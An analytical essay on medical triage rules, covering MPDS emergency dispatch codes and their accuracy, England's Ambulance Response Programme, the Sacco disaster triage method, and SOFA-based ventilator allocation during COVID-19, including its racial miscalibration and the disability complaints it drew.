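Suppose a woman calls because her 58-year-old husband has chest pain. The call-taker begins with the same entry questions as on every call: where he is, what exactly happened, and whether he is awake and breathing. If she had said he was unconscious and not breathing, the call-taker would have assigned the highest level, Echo, and sent help before asking anything else. According to IAED Journal, the Academy's magazine, Echo lets a service send the closest trained crew of any kind, including police officers or firefighters who carry a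 defibrillator.

The husband is awake, so the call-taker turns to card 10, for chest pain. Its questions lead to a determinant code made up of the card number, a letter for the level and a number for the specific finding. The codes below come from *Medical Priority Dispatch Minimum Response Assignments for Emergency Medical Dispatch (EMD) Categories* (2025), a policy of ICEMA, the agency that oversees ambulance services in San Bernardino County, California.

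| Code | What the caller reports |
|---|---|
| 10-D-1 | Not alert |
| 10-D-2 | Difficulty speaking between breaths |
| 10-D-3 | Changing colour |
| 10-D-4 | Clammy |
| 10-C-1 | Abnormal breathing |
| 10-C-2 | History of heart attack or angina |
| 10-C-3 | Cocaine |
| 10-C-4 | Breathing normally, over 35 |
| 10-A-1 | Breathing normally, under 35 |

If the husband is alert, is breathing normally and has no history of heart trouble, his code is 10-C-4. If his wife adds that his skin is clammy, the code becomes 10-D-4. A man of 30 with the same pain and no other symptoms would be coded 10-A-1.

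### Who sets the code and who sets the response

The Academy sets the codes, which describe the patient's problem, and each local service decides which vehicles to send for each code. Clawson and Dernocoeur compare this to hospital billing, where every hospital uses the same diagnosis codes but charges its own prices.

Clawson and Dernocoeur place the letters on a grid, with one axis for how fast help should travel and the other for how skilled the crew should be. The letters are therefore not a single scale of severity, though they are easy to misread as one. In Clawson and Dernocoeur's example, a Charlie call gets an advanced crew without lights and sirens, because the patient needs a paramedic's judgement more than speed. A Bravo call gets the nearest basic crew with sirens, because someone should see the patient quickly. Delta calls get both speed and advanced skills, and Alpha calls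 need neither. A sixth level, Omega, is for callers whom the service can refer elsewhere, such as to a poison centre.

Local services can depart from this pattern. ICEMA requires an advanced crew to respond first to every chest pain code, even 10-A-1, but allows a basic crew to respond first to ordinary back pain. Version 11.1 of MPDS had 296 codes, but Clawson and Dernocoeur estimated that the average service used only about three different responses.

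The Academy makes value judgements when it decides which symptoms count, where to set the age cut-off and which kind of error to prefer. IAED Journal's *Does the MPDS Over-Triage* quotes Clawson, who compares dispatch to putting in golf and says it is occasionally fine to hit the ball past the hole but never to leave it short. Following this rule literally would mean sending an advanced crew with sirens to every caller. The Academy's use of Alpha codes shows that it accepts some risk of under-triage, though it doesn't state how much.

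The local service has to weigh speed against the danger of driving fast and the need to keep crews free. Clawson and Dernocoeur tell planners to ask whether time will change the outcome, how much leeway the problem allows, how much time sirens would save, what delays the local system already has, and whether the patient will wait in the hospital anyway. When the fire district in Tualatin, Oregon, adopted MPDS in 1985, it cut its use of sirens from all calls to 38% of them. The average response time rose by 27 seconds, to just under five minutes.

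Alameda County, California, wrote its judgement down as a formula, which JEMS's *One EMS System Develops a Rational 911 Response* (2019) describes. For each code, planners took the rate of transport to hospital (T), the rate of time-critical cases (C) and the rate of deaths in the field (D), and calculated

risk priority number = (2T + 1) × (3C + 1) × (4D + 1).

The effect of the weights of 2, 3 and 4 depends on the units, although they seem to give deaths the most influence. If planners enter rates as fractions, a rise in field deaths from 0 to 5% increases the result by 20%, the same as a rise in transport from 50% to 70%. If they enter percentages as whole numbers, the same rise in deaths multiplies the result by 21.

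### How accurate the codes are

Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, reviewed 18 studies of several dispatch systems, published from 2012 to 2017, and rated the overall quality of the evidence as low or very low. The studies differed too much to pool. For instance, call-takers' sensitivity for cardiac arrest ranged from 66% to 93%.

The largest MPDS study in the review, by Ball and colleagues, covered 211,473 ambulance dispatches in Perth, Australia. MPDS gave top priority to 93% of the patients whom paramedics judged time-critical, with a specificity of 49%. Only about 6% of top-priority patients were time-critical, mainly because such patients made up about 3% of the total.

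The same MPDS codes can produce a different balance of errors when a different committee ranks their urgency. Quebec's call-takers use MPDS codes, but a provincial committee decides how urgent each code is. Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system*, compared those priorities with paramedics' findings for 96,099 dispatches around Quebec City and calculated what would have happened under the standard MPDS priorities. Quebec's priorities missed 5.5% of the patients who turned out to need urgent transport, while the standard ones would have missed 10%. But Quebec's also treated 75% of stable patients as urgent, compared with 67% under the standard ones.

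Nicoletta and colleagues' headline figures make that difference look much smaller. They report under-triage of 5.4% for Quebec's priorities and 7.2% for the standard ones. These are shares of the calls ranked as non-urgent, although their methods section defines under-triage as a share of urgent patients. The choice of denominator matters even more for single complaints. They list allergic reactions among the complaints with the most under-triage, because 19 of the 107 calls ranked non-urgent (18%) were urgent. But call-takers correctly ranked another 384 allergic reactions as urgent, so they missed only 5% of the urgent ones. For abdominal pain, the reported under-triage was 7%, yet call-takers missed 123 of 343 urgent patients, or 36%. Clawson and Dernocoeur use abdominal pain as their example of a complaint that creates a false sense of urgency. Most such calls are not urgent, but the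 Quebec figures show that ranking them low can miss many patients who are.

In June 2023 the committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered it for 24. Between 2022 and 2023, sensitivity rose from 94.4% to 95.5% and specificity fell from 25.6% to 22.6%. With the study's overall mix of patients, this means the system ranks about 11 additional stable patients as urgent for each additional urgent patient it identifies.

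The Academy objected to the study. In *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error*, Scott, Clawson and colleagues (2025) argued that Nicoletta and colleagues had wrongly combined three levels as "urgent". They added that a patient can need a prompt assessment and still turn out to be stable. Their example was a patient aged 35 or over with chest pain and no other symptoms, for whom the standard response is one advanced ambulance without sirens.

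The first point is partly right, since the priority levels do differ. Paramedics found 49% of patients at Quebec's highest priority to be unstable or potentially unstable, compared with 33% at the second and 14% at the third. But ambulances must use sirens for the second level, and two-thirds of those patients were stable. The second point is generally sound, because a dispatcher has to act on risk rather than a diagnosis. However, the chest pain example doesn't suit this study, because Quebec's criteria already count chest pain in anyone over 35 as urgent.

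### Criteria-based dispatch and NHS Pathways

Many European services give the call-taker more freedom. In criteria-based dispatch, the call-taker follows guidelines and chooses what to ask. *Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre*, a study from Geneva, notes that this approach is especially common in centres staffed by nurses or paramedics. In Sweden, call-takers without medical training use it after a 14-week course. They check breathing and consciousness, choose one of 30 chapters and match the patient to the criteria for a priority from 1 to 4, with 4 for people who need only transport. They can also ask a nurse to join or take over the call.

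Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues (2022), in *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers*, did not find that adding a nurse's medical knowledge improved call-takers' decisions. Call-takers working alone gave the same priority as the ambulance crew in 51% of calls, compared with 42% when a nurse helped. They identified 55% of the most urgent patients without a nurse and 30% with one. Nurses assisted with only 5% of calls, and call-takers decided when to ask for help, probably for the harder calls, so this is not a fair test of nurses.

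*A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* reports a simulation in which 53 Swedish call-takers handled calls from actors, using the existing index for half the calls and a new four-level protocol for the rest. They chose the right priority in 54% of calls with the index and 48% with the new protocol. Sensitivity for the highest priority was 83% with the index and 54% with the new protocol, so the wording and structure of the guidance mattered even with the same staff.

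These results don't show whether scripts or criteria work better. Swedish crews rated about 45% of patients in the two most urgent groups, whereas the Perth paramedics judged about 3% time-critical. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre*, a Swiss study by Dami and colleagues, reported over-triage of 78% and under-triage of 4.6%, close to Quebec's figures. Dami and colleagues point out that dispatch has no agreed limits for over-triage and under-triage, as trauma does. Their under-triage figure is also a share of low-priority calls. As a share of patients who needed a high priority, it was 14%.

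NHS Pathways, which about half of England's ambulance services were using by the mid-2010s, is scripted like MPDS but built from linked decision trees that can lead to an ambulance, another service or advice. It can take longer than MPDS. In the South West, 19% of NHS Pathways calls in the second most urgent category took more than five minutes. In Yorkshire, which used AMPDS, fewer than 4% of calls in the two most urgent categories took that long.

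### England changes the rule

Until 2015, English ambulance services had 60 seconds to assess most emergency calls before the clock started on their response-time target. For nearly half of all calls, the target was to arrive within eight minutes. Services therefore often sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong, sometimes several to one patient, and cancelled the ones they did not need. The arrival of a car could stop the clock even if the patient then had to wait for an ambulance. Research had linked such fast responses to better survival only for cardiac arrest, which accounted for about 0.6% of calls.

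NHS England's Ambulance Response Programme changed the rule in two steps. The first gave call-takers up to 180 seconds, and later 240, to finish assessing a call before anyone had to dispatch a vehicle. To protect patients who could not wait, ambulance services added three questions about consciousness and breathing at the start of the call. If the patient was not breathing, or was unconscious with noisy breathing, they sent help immediately.

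A team at the University of Sheffield evaluated both steps. For the first, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017), in *Ambulance Response Programme Evaluation of Phase 1 and Phase 2*, compared weekly data from four services that started in October 2015 with data from four that had not yet changed. A second analysis added London and the South West, which had started earlier. The share of Red 2 patients (the second most urgent category) reached within the eight-minute target rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to the comparison services.

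That figure needs careful interpretation because the clock could now start up to two minutes later. Turner and colleagues argue that the gain is real, since dispatchers were also waiting longer before sending anyone. Measured from the moment the call connected, the median time to reach Red 2 patients did not change. The 95th percentile, the time within which crews reached 95% of them, fell by almost three minutes, so fewer patients waited a very long time. Less urgent patients waited a median of about two and a half minutes longer.

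The clearest gain was that services assigned 60 fewer vehicles per 1,000 Red 2 incidents and 120 fewer per 1,000 less urgent ones. Turner and colleagues estimated that services nationwide could avoid about 10,000 assignments a week. The extra time did not increase the share of callers whom staff could help by telephone alone. Allowing 300 seconds began to reverse the benefits.

The opening questions identified between 45% and 75% of the most urgent calls in the four services that supplied data. South Central Ambulance Service found that most of the calls it missed fell under four descriptions, including seizures and breathing problems, and began sending help immediately for those. This caught more emergencies but increased over-triage. The programme did not send help immediately for calls about an unexpected death. A third of these patients were in cardiac arrest, but most of the patients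 were thought to be beyond saving. Turner and colleagues wanted outcome data to check this assumption. The policy is close to SALT's expectant category, except that no responder has seen the patient.

### New categories for the same codes

The second step kept the AMPDS and NHS Pathways codes but changed the categories to which services assigned them. Clinicians reviewed every code and asked how much delay was likely to affect the outcome. Their first attempt, in 2016, put 73% to 86% of calls in a single "amber" group, too many for dispatchers to rank. They then divided calls into four categories, and NHS England later set targets for each.

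| Category | Examples | Extra delay that may affect outcome | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cardiac arrest, blocked airway | 1 minute | 7 minutes on average, 90% within 15 |
| 2 | Probable heart attack, stroke, sepsis | 15 minutes | 18 minutes on average, 90% within 40 |
| 3 | Smaller burns, abdominal pain | 1 hour or more | 90% within 2 hours |
| 4 | Problems that are not urgent | Not stated | 90% within 3 hours |

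The target for a man with a probable heart attack thus changed from eight minutes to an average of 18, although his condition and code were the same. The Category 2 target also allows one patient in ten to wait more than 40 minutes, even though the clinicians thought that 15 extra minutes could affect the outcome. The targets reflect what the available ambulances can achieve as well as the need described in the definitions.

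Three services tried the categories. Category 1 made up 6% to 7% of incidents in the two that used NHS Pathways for some or all calls, and 11% in Yorkshire, which used only AMPDS. The difference in software probably explains part of that gap. Half of Category 1 patients got a response within seven minutes and 90% within 13. For Category 2 patients likely to need transport, the average wait ranged from 11.5 minutes in the West Midlands to 21 minutes in the South West.

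The clinicians had also tried to separate patients who would need transport from those a crew could treat at home. In the West Midlands, crews took 70% of Category 2 patients in the first group to hospital and 64% of those in the second, so call-takers could barely tell the two groups apart by telephone.

The evidence for this second step is weaker because no service still using the old categories could serve as a comparison. Turner and colleagues said they could not call the new model better or worse, only different. Services reported no serious incidents that they attributed to either step, which is reassuring, but such reports depend on staff noticing harm and linking it to the new rule. NHS England (2017) asked its board to adopt the opening questions, the extra assessment time and the new categories nationally.

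### Objections to scripts

One complaint is that scripts waste time when the emergency is obvious. Some staff in the English pilots disliked holding back a vehicle when they felt sure the call would turn out to be urgent. Echo codes and England's three opening questions address much of this complaint by letting dispatchers send help before the full interview. In London, adding the questions cut the average time to identify a possible cardiac arrest from 65 seconds to 35.

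Callers' descriptions are a harder problem. English crews complained that many patients reported as unconscious with noisy breathing were drunk. Bohm and Kurland cite a study in which more than one in ten strokes were reported as "sick person" and about as many again as a fall, so the call-taker may open the wrong card before asking the useful questions. Defenders of scripts reply that fixed questions at least make results depend less on who answers the telephone, and let supervisors check afterwards whether the call-taker asked them. Such checks can't show whether the questions themselves are good.

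Scripts also offer legal protection. Clawson and Dernocoeur advise services to record why they chose any unusual response, so that the record becomes their own standard of practice. Call-takers may send more than the assigned response, but may send less only if the patient or the situation has improved. They can therefore be blamed for sending too little but not for sending too much, which probably adds to over-triage.

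The last objection concerns ownership. Copyright and patents protect MPDS, and local services may not move or delete a code. They can propose changes to the Academy, which considered more than 400 proposals for version 11.0. The Academy says central control keeps codes comparable between cities and countries, and the Quebec study depended on that consistency. But much of the research also comes from inside the Academy. Scott and colleagues cite seven studies to show that higher codes go with sicker patients, and four of those studies share at least one author with their letter. Outside researchers can compare codes with outcomes, as Nicoletta and colleagues did, but only the Academy can rewrite a card's questions if they find that it misses a third of urgent patients.

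## The Sacco method and pandemic ventilator scores: rules that state what they maximise

START, SALT and MPDS sort people into categories without stating what the sorting should maximise. Keen's surgeons aimed at the greatest good of the greatest number, which nobody can calculate without first defining "good". In 2005 William Sacco and colleagues published a disaster triage method that defines it as the expected number of survivors. Fifteen years later, American states and hospitals that feared running out of ventilators wrote rules with much the same aim. Those rules soon drew legal complaints, and researchers tested them on the records of many thousands of patients.

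### How the Sacco method sets the order

*Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009) sets out the method for military-age casualties. A responder scores a casualty's breathing, pulse and best response from 0 to 4 each, then adds the three scores to get a total from 0 to 12.

| Points | Breaths a minute | Pulse a minute | Best response |
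|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 1 | 1–9 | 1–40 | Stiff bending or straightening of the limbs |
| 2 | 36 or more | 41–60 | Pulls away from pain |
| 3 | 25–35 | 121 or more | Reaches for the source of pain |
| 4 | 10–24 | 61–120 | Obeys commands |

A man who breathes 30 times a minute, has a pulse of 130 and pulls away from a painful pinch scores 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

The next step turns the score into a chance of survival. Navin and colleagues used the Pennsylvania trauma registry, which records patients at the state's trauma centres. For gunshot wounds they had 4,156 patients scored at the scene, of whom 695 died, and they fitted the curve

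P = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4.70 + 0.70 × score)).

A score of 8 gives a 71% chance of survival and a score of 4 gives 13%. On records held back for testing, a patient who survived had a higher estimate than one who died about 94% of the time.

Those records can't show what happens to a casualty who waits for hours, because hospitals treat the people who reach them. Navin and colleagues asked 11 trauma experts, including surgeons, nurses and paramedics, to estimate how each score would change every half hour for six hours with little or no treatment. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts see one another's anonymous estimates and reasons, then revise their own. The Sacco method uses the medians of the revised estimates.

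A program then looks for the order that saves the most people. Let n(s) be the number of casualties with first score s, R(t) the number whom the ambulances can take in period t, P(s,t) the chance of survival for someone with first score s who leaves in period t, and V(s,t) the number of such people who leave then. The program chooses the values of V to

maximise Σ P(s,t) × V(s,t), summed over all scores and periods,

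subject to

- Σ V(s,t) over all scores ≤ R(t), for each period (no more people leave than the ambulances can carry);
- Σ V(s,t) over all periods ≤ n(s), for each score (nobody leaves twice).

This is a linear programme, a standard type of problem that commercial software solves in seconds. Planners can run it again whenever another ambulance arrives and can add limits on hospital places.

### One ambulance or two

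Suppose four people have gunshot wounds. Three score 8 and one scores 4. Each ambulance takes one person and returns after an hour. Navin and colleagues' tables give these chances of survival by time of departure, ignoring the journey itself:

| First score | Now | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71% | 71% | 54% | 23% |
| 4 | 13% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

With two ambulances, everyone can leave within an hour. If the person who scores 4 goes in the first pair, the expected number of survivors is 0.13 + 0.71 + 0.71 + 0.71 = 2.26. If that person waits for the second pair, it is 2.15. The worst-injured person should therefore leave at once, because waiting an hour does not lower the others' chances of survival.

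With one ambulance, the last person leaves after three hours. Taking the worst-injured person first gives 0.13 + 0.71 + 0.54 + 0.23 = 1.61 expected survivors, and taking that person last gives 1.97. The best order has reversed, although the injuries are the same. SALT's question about survival "given current resources" allows for the same reversal, but the responder has to do the calculation.

The order also changes over time. When the hospital is 90 minutes away, Navin and colleagues' rules for gunshot wounds give priority to patients with scores of 7, 6 and 5 in the first half hour. By the third half hour, patients with scores of 8 and 9 come first, because those who most needed an early ambulance are by then unlikely to live.

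### Comparisons with START

Navin and colleagues ran 18 simulations, each with 60 casualties. The Sacco method raised expected survivors by 22% to 429%, even compared with the best order START allows. In a scenario with an even mix of injuries and transport for 20 people every half hour, they expected 17 survivors under the Sacco method and 10.5 to 12.2 under START, out of a possible 18.6. With the same casualties but transport for only six every half hour, they expected 11.2 survivors under the Sacco method and 0.8 to 4.3 under START.

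Two features of these simulations favour the Sacco method. First, Navin and colleagues counted survivors using the same survival and deterioration tables that the program used to choose its order. No other order can do better on those tables than the optimal one, so the simulations can't test whether the tables are right. Second, the researchers treated every casualty with a score of 6, 7 or 8 as "delayed" (yellow tag) under START. To get a yellow tag, a casualty must obey commands, which earns 4 points, and breathe no more than 30 times a minute. Such a person can score 8 or less only by breathing fewer than ten times a minute or having a pulse of 40 or below. Most real casualties with those scores would get a red tag, as would the man in the scoring example. START would then leave the order of nearly all 60 people to the crew, and the number of survivors would depend on how well the crew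 chose.

The Sacco method showed a smaller advantage in tests outside the simulations. In the large 2013 registry comparison, the Sacco score predicted death only slightly better than START. In an exercise with 99 actors and mannequins, responders scored casualties correctly 92% of the time with the Sacco method and 71% with START, according to *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel*. The responders still preferred START, which they wrongly believed was more accurate and faster.

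### Objections to the method

The most serious objection is that much of the ordering depends on experts' guesses about deterioration. In the gunshot table, someone who scores 8 stays at 8 for an hour, but someone who scores 7 falls to 5 within half an hour, and their chance of survival drops from 54% to 23%. A one-point difference at the first check therefore decides whether a person can safely wait. If the three people in the example who scored 8 would actually stay at 8 for three hours, the worst-injured person should go first even with one ambulance (2.26 expected survivors against 2.14). But any rule that puts one person ahead of another relies on assumptions about who can wait, and START's assumptions are not set out in a table that a critic could check.

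The need for a computer is less of a drawback because Navin and colleagues also wrote printed rules that a medic can follow without one. These rules came close to the best order in every simulation. At worst, they gave 13.7 expected survivors, compared with 14.5 for the program.

The score also relies on physiology, as START does. In a Navy registry, medics had tagged 28% of combat patients with a perfect score of 12 as minimal, 25% as delayed and 22% as immediate. Navin and colleagues present this as evidence that current tags are inconsistent. Some of the tags may instead reflect serious injuries that had not yet changed the patient's breathing or pulse. The man who walked away from the overturned bus holding his belly would probably also score 12.

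Ownership is another obstacle. Navin and colleagues worked at ThinkSharp, a company in Maryland, and HMP Global Learning Network's *A Disaster Doesn't Have to Be a Disaster* calls the method "patent-pending". The formula and survival tables are published, so outsiders can check them, but readers must ask the authors for the deterioration tables for blunt and blast injuries. The method has not been widely accepted.

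### Crisis standards of care

In 2020, planners feared a ventilator shortage that would develop more slowly than an emergency such as a bombing and affect whole states. Crisis standards of care are the policies that health systems follow when a disaster substantially changes the care they can deliver. Once intensive care is full, US standards give priority to the patients most likely to survive rather than those who arrived first.

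Most plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to predict survival. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* explains that a European working group developed it in 1994 to describe organ failure in intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors score the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, nervous system and blood clotting from 0 to 4 each, so the total runs from 0 to 24, with higher totals meaning worse organ failure. Healio's *SOFA score 'inadequate' for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) cites a survey of 26 hospital ventilator policies, 20 of which used SOFA. CHEST's *Operationalizing Crisis Standards of Care* reports that 58% of state protocols used SOFA, and that in another sample 55.6% of protocols refused critical care to patients who scored above 11.

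Planners disagreed about where to set the cutoffs. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) compare three influential systems in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*. Pennsylvania's gives top priority to patients with scores below 6, New York's to those below 8 and Maryland's to those below 9. A patient with a score of 7 is therefore in the top group in New York and Maryland but in the second group in Pennsylvania. Lowest priority starts at 12 in Pennsylvania and New York and at 15 in Maryland.

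Massachusetts gave patients 1 to 4 points for their SOFA score, plus 2 or 4 more if they had serious long-term illness, and prioritised those with the fewest points. Someone with a SOFA score of 7 and a major long-term condition got 2 + 2 = 4 points, which put them in the middle of three priority groups.

In the two studies of pandemic patients discussed below that report whether hospitals used their triage rules, the hospitals never ran short enough to do so. Evidence about the rules' effects therefore comes from applying them afterwards to the records of patients who were treated.

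### Four aims and two patients

Suppose one ventilator is available and two patients will die without it. The first is 72, has an 80% chance of surviving with the ventilator and would then live about eight more years. The second is 30 and sicker, has a 50% chance of surviving with it and would then live about 50 more years.

| Aim | Patient aged 72 | Patient aged 30 | Who gets the ventilator |
|---|---|---|---|
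| Save the most lives | 0.8 expected survivors | 0.5 expected survivors | The 72-year-old |
| Save the most life-years | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 years | 0.5 × 50 = 25 years | The 30-year-old |
| Give equal chances | 50% chance of the ventilator | 50% chance of the ventilator | Whoever wins a coin toss |
| Help the worst off | Less ill | More ill | The 30-year-old |

*Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises a framework that Emanuel and colleagues published early in the pandemic, which includes versions of all four aims. The framework also includes instrumental value, which means giving priority to people who can help others, such as nurses. The American doctors who gave penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea in 1943 followed that principle.

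The argument for saving the most lives begins from equality. *Ethical heuristics for pandemic allocation of ventilators across hospitals* reports the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that we save the larger number because each person counts for one. Frances Kamm added that someone who tosses a coin between one person and many acts as they would between one and one, so the additional people make no difference. These arguments apply most directly when one choice saves more people than another, but in the example there is only one person on each side. A defender of saving the most lives therefore has to appeal to the policy as a whole. Over 100 such choices, always picking the older patient saves 80 people, while tossing a coin saves about 65. A defender of equal chances can reply that always picking the older patient gives the 100 younger patients no chance, although each had an even chance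 of living if treated.

Some people favour maximising life-years because they think 50 more years is a greater benefit than eight. *Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines for the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a guide from Fresno, California, adds that society also gains from the additional years. But maximising life-years counts against anyone whose illness or disability shortens their life. If the 30-year-old had a heart condition and could expect only ten more years, their total would fall to 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the ventilator would go to the 72-year-old.

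"Worst off" can mean the sickest, as it did for Larrey, or the person who has had the fewest years of life. The second meaning underlies the "fair innings" argument, that everyone is entitled to an average lifespan. According to *Systemising triage*, the intensive-care society of Australia and New Zealand accepted this as a way to choose between patients of similar clinical priority, while Belgium's advisory committee on bioethics rejected it, as did Spain's health ministry, which considered it a violation of equal human dignity. Supporters reply that age differs from other traits because everyone who is old was once young and would have had the same advantage then.

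Length of treatment complicates even the simplest aim. If the older patient needs the ventilator for 20 days and patients like the younger one need it for five, four younger patients could use it in turn, for two expected survivors instead of 0.8. *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* therefore proposes an algorithm that prioritises patients with a high chance of survival and a short expected treatment. SOFA tiers ignore length of treatment. They also rank patients by predicted risk of death rather than by how much the ventilator would improve their chances, so they can favour someone who might have lived without it.

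### Weak prediction in COVID-19 patients

A triage rule meant to save lives must predict who will survive. Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 COVID-19 patients in 18 intensive-care units in the south-western United States, all of whom went on to need a ventilator. Nearly 60% died or left for hospice care. SOFA scored 0.59 for predicting death, where 0.5 is chance, and age alone scored 0.66. Healio reports that most patients had 3 or 4 points for their lungs and 0 or 1 for each other organ system. COVID-19 had damaged the lungs of nearly every patient, so their SOFA scores differed little.

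Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, examined a wider group of 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals, 90% of them positive for COVID-19. They built their models on the Chicago-area hospitals and tested them on those around St Louis. There SOFA scored 0.54, and New York's three tiers scored 0.51, which is barely better than drawing lots. Adding age raised the result to 0.62. (The abstract gives 0.66, which is the figure for the Chicago hospitals.)

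The errors were largest at the extremes of age. The SOFA model predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For those over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died. Hermsen and colleagues' revised score is SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18), so ten years of age count as much as 2.6 SOFA points. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 8 gets 11.1, and a 70-year-old with a score of 4 gets 17.5. The revised score therefore puts the younger patient first, reversing the order that SOFA alone would give.

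SOFA does better in more varied groups. *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.68 for SOFA and 0.76 for a score based on laboratory tests among 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022) reported 0.79 for Massachusetts's combined score among 498 intensive-care patients with and without COVID-19. But a pandemic rule has to choose among people who are all very ill with the same disease, and SOFA did worst in that kind of group.

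Better prediction can serve more than one aim. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* simulated five protocols on 3,707 admissions in New York, with one bed for every two patients. Ranking by age band saved about 29 lives and 3,400 life-years per thousand patients. New York's protocol saved about 13 lives and Maryland's 8.5, with roughly 420 life-years each. Saving the most lives and saving the most life-years favour different patients in the table above, but in this simulation ranking by age band did better on both measures, because young patients were more likely to survive and had longer to live.

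### Miscalibration between Black and white patients

Miller and colleagues used 111,885 intensive-care stays from 2014 and 2015 to check whether Black and white patients with the same SOFA score had the same risk of death. The two groups had almost identical score distributions, with a median of 4 in each, but Black patients were less likely to die than white patients at the same priority level. In Pennsylvania's top priority tier, 2.7% of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died.

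The cut-offs were therefore too strict for Black patients. Miller and colleagues had to raise the threshold for them by two points to give the two groups the same odds of death within each hospital. Under a severe shortage, when only the top tier gets care, Pennsylvania's cut-off would have wrongly lowered the priority of 2,601 of 16,688 Black patients' stays, or 15.6%. Under a mild shortage the number fell to 379, but this was more than half of the 669 that the rule would have excluded.

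Part of the cause is creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to judge kidney function. Black patients have higher levels on average than white patients with the same kidney function, and chronic kidney disease can raise the score as much as sudden kidney failure does. Ashana and colleagues found the same overestimate and reduced it by leaving creatinine out. They estimated that SOFA would wrongly exclude about 9% of all Black patients from the highest priority. Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a plain account of the study by one of the team, explains that this is 81% of the Black patients whom the rule would place in lower categories.

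Age is another likely cause. Black patients in Miller and colleagues' data were on average nearly eight years younger than white patients, so a score that ignores age will tend to overstate their risk. But Miller and colleagues still found a gap after adjusting for age, other illnesses and diagnosis. In Hermsen and colleagues' St Louis data, adding age to SOFA lowered the predicted death rate among Black patients only from 13.6% to 13.4%, compared with an actual rate of 12.0%.

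*Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, however, reports no significant link between race and priority score among 1,127 patients at two hospitals. Miller and colleagues reply that comparing scores misses the problem, because two groups can have the same scores but different chances of survival, as the groups in their own data did. Their data predate COVID-19, but *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports that, among COVID-19 patients, Black patients had higher SOFA scores but not significantly higher mortality. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* shows that two intensive-care scores other than SOFA also overpredicted deaths, most markedly for African American and Hispanic patients.

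Even a perfectly calibrated score could result in fewer ventilators for Black patients if more of them arrived seriously ill. Riviello and colleagues may have found a case of this in Boston. Massachusetts's score predicted death about equally well for Black and white patients, yet 12 of 79 Black patients (15.2%) fell into the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of 419 other patients (8.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Black patients were compared with white patients alone, so it may be partly chance. If it is real, removing creatinine from the score would not fix it, and planners would have to decide how much weight to give fairness between groups when it conflicts with saving the most lives.

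Riviello and colleagues compared the score with the obvious alternative, a lottery, in a simulation of the 244 patients who had been on ventilators. They assumed that anyone denied a ventilator would die. When there were 30 too few ventilators, the score led to 8 additional deaths and the lottery to 23. When there were 140 too few, the score led to 76 and the lottery to 88, a difference that could be due to chance. The lottery did not consistently reduce deaths among Black patients or any other racial group.

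### Disability and age complaints

Alabama's 2010 ventilator plan listed "profound mental retardation" and "moderate to severe dementia" as grounds for refusing a ventilator, and also appeared to allow age cut-offs. The Center for Public Representation, one of the groups that complained about the plan, wrote in *Alabama Withdraws Discriminatory Ventilator Rationing Policy* (2020) that it ordered hospitals not to offer ventilators to patients with these conditions, which put disabled adults and children at serious risk. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but the old plan was still on state websites and it was unclear whether it still applied.

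The civil-rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) took up the complaint. In April, Alabama agreed to remove the old plan, say publicly that it was not in effect, and avoid singling out particular disabilities or using age cut-offs in future, according to HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). The office closed the case without a finding of liability. A coalition of disability groups filed nearly a dozen such complaints, according to DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020). By late June, Tennessee had become the fourth state to reach an agreement with the office (Bloomberg Law, *Tennessee Updates Virus Plan After Disability Groups Protest*, 2020).

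The complaints about disability were well founded even if saving lives is all that matters. An intellectual disability does not by itself show that a patient will die on a ventilator, so a blanket exclusion loses lives as well as denying equal treatment. Age is different, because it predicts death better than SOFA does. HHS objected to "blunt" cut-offs that ruled people out without an individual assessment, but many states went further and removed age or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the law did not require this. The HHS guidance was not binding, no court tested it, and federal rules let a programme use age as a proxy for a characteristic that it needs to know and can't practicably measure for each person. Hermsen and colleagues regard short-term survival as such a characteristic.

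Their legal argument is plausible but untested. In their data, leaving age out moved priority away from younger patients who would probably have lived. It may also have made the racial error slightly worse.

### The defence of a written rule

Defenders of explicit rules can argue that these failures could be examined and challenged because the rules were written down. Disability groups could challenge Alabama's exclusions, Miller and colleagues could calculate that a two-point change would equalise the odds, and Ashana and colleagues could remove creatinine and recalculate the score. A doctor who decides at the bedside that one patient has better prospects than another may be biased without knowing it, and leaves no cut-off to adjust. The HHS official who announced the Alabama agreement also said that states were "encouraged to adopt clear triage policies" within the law.

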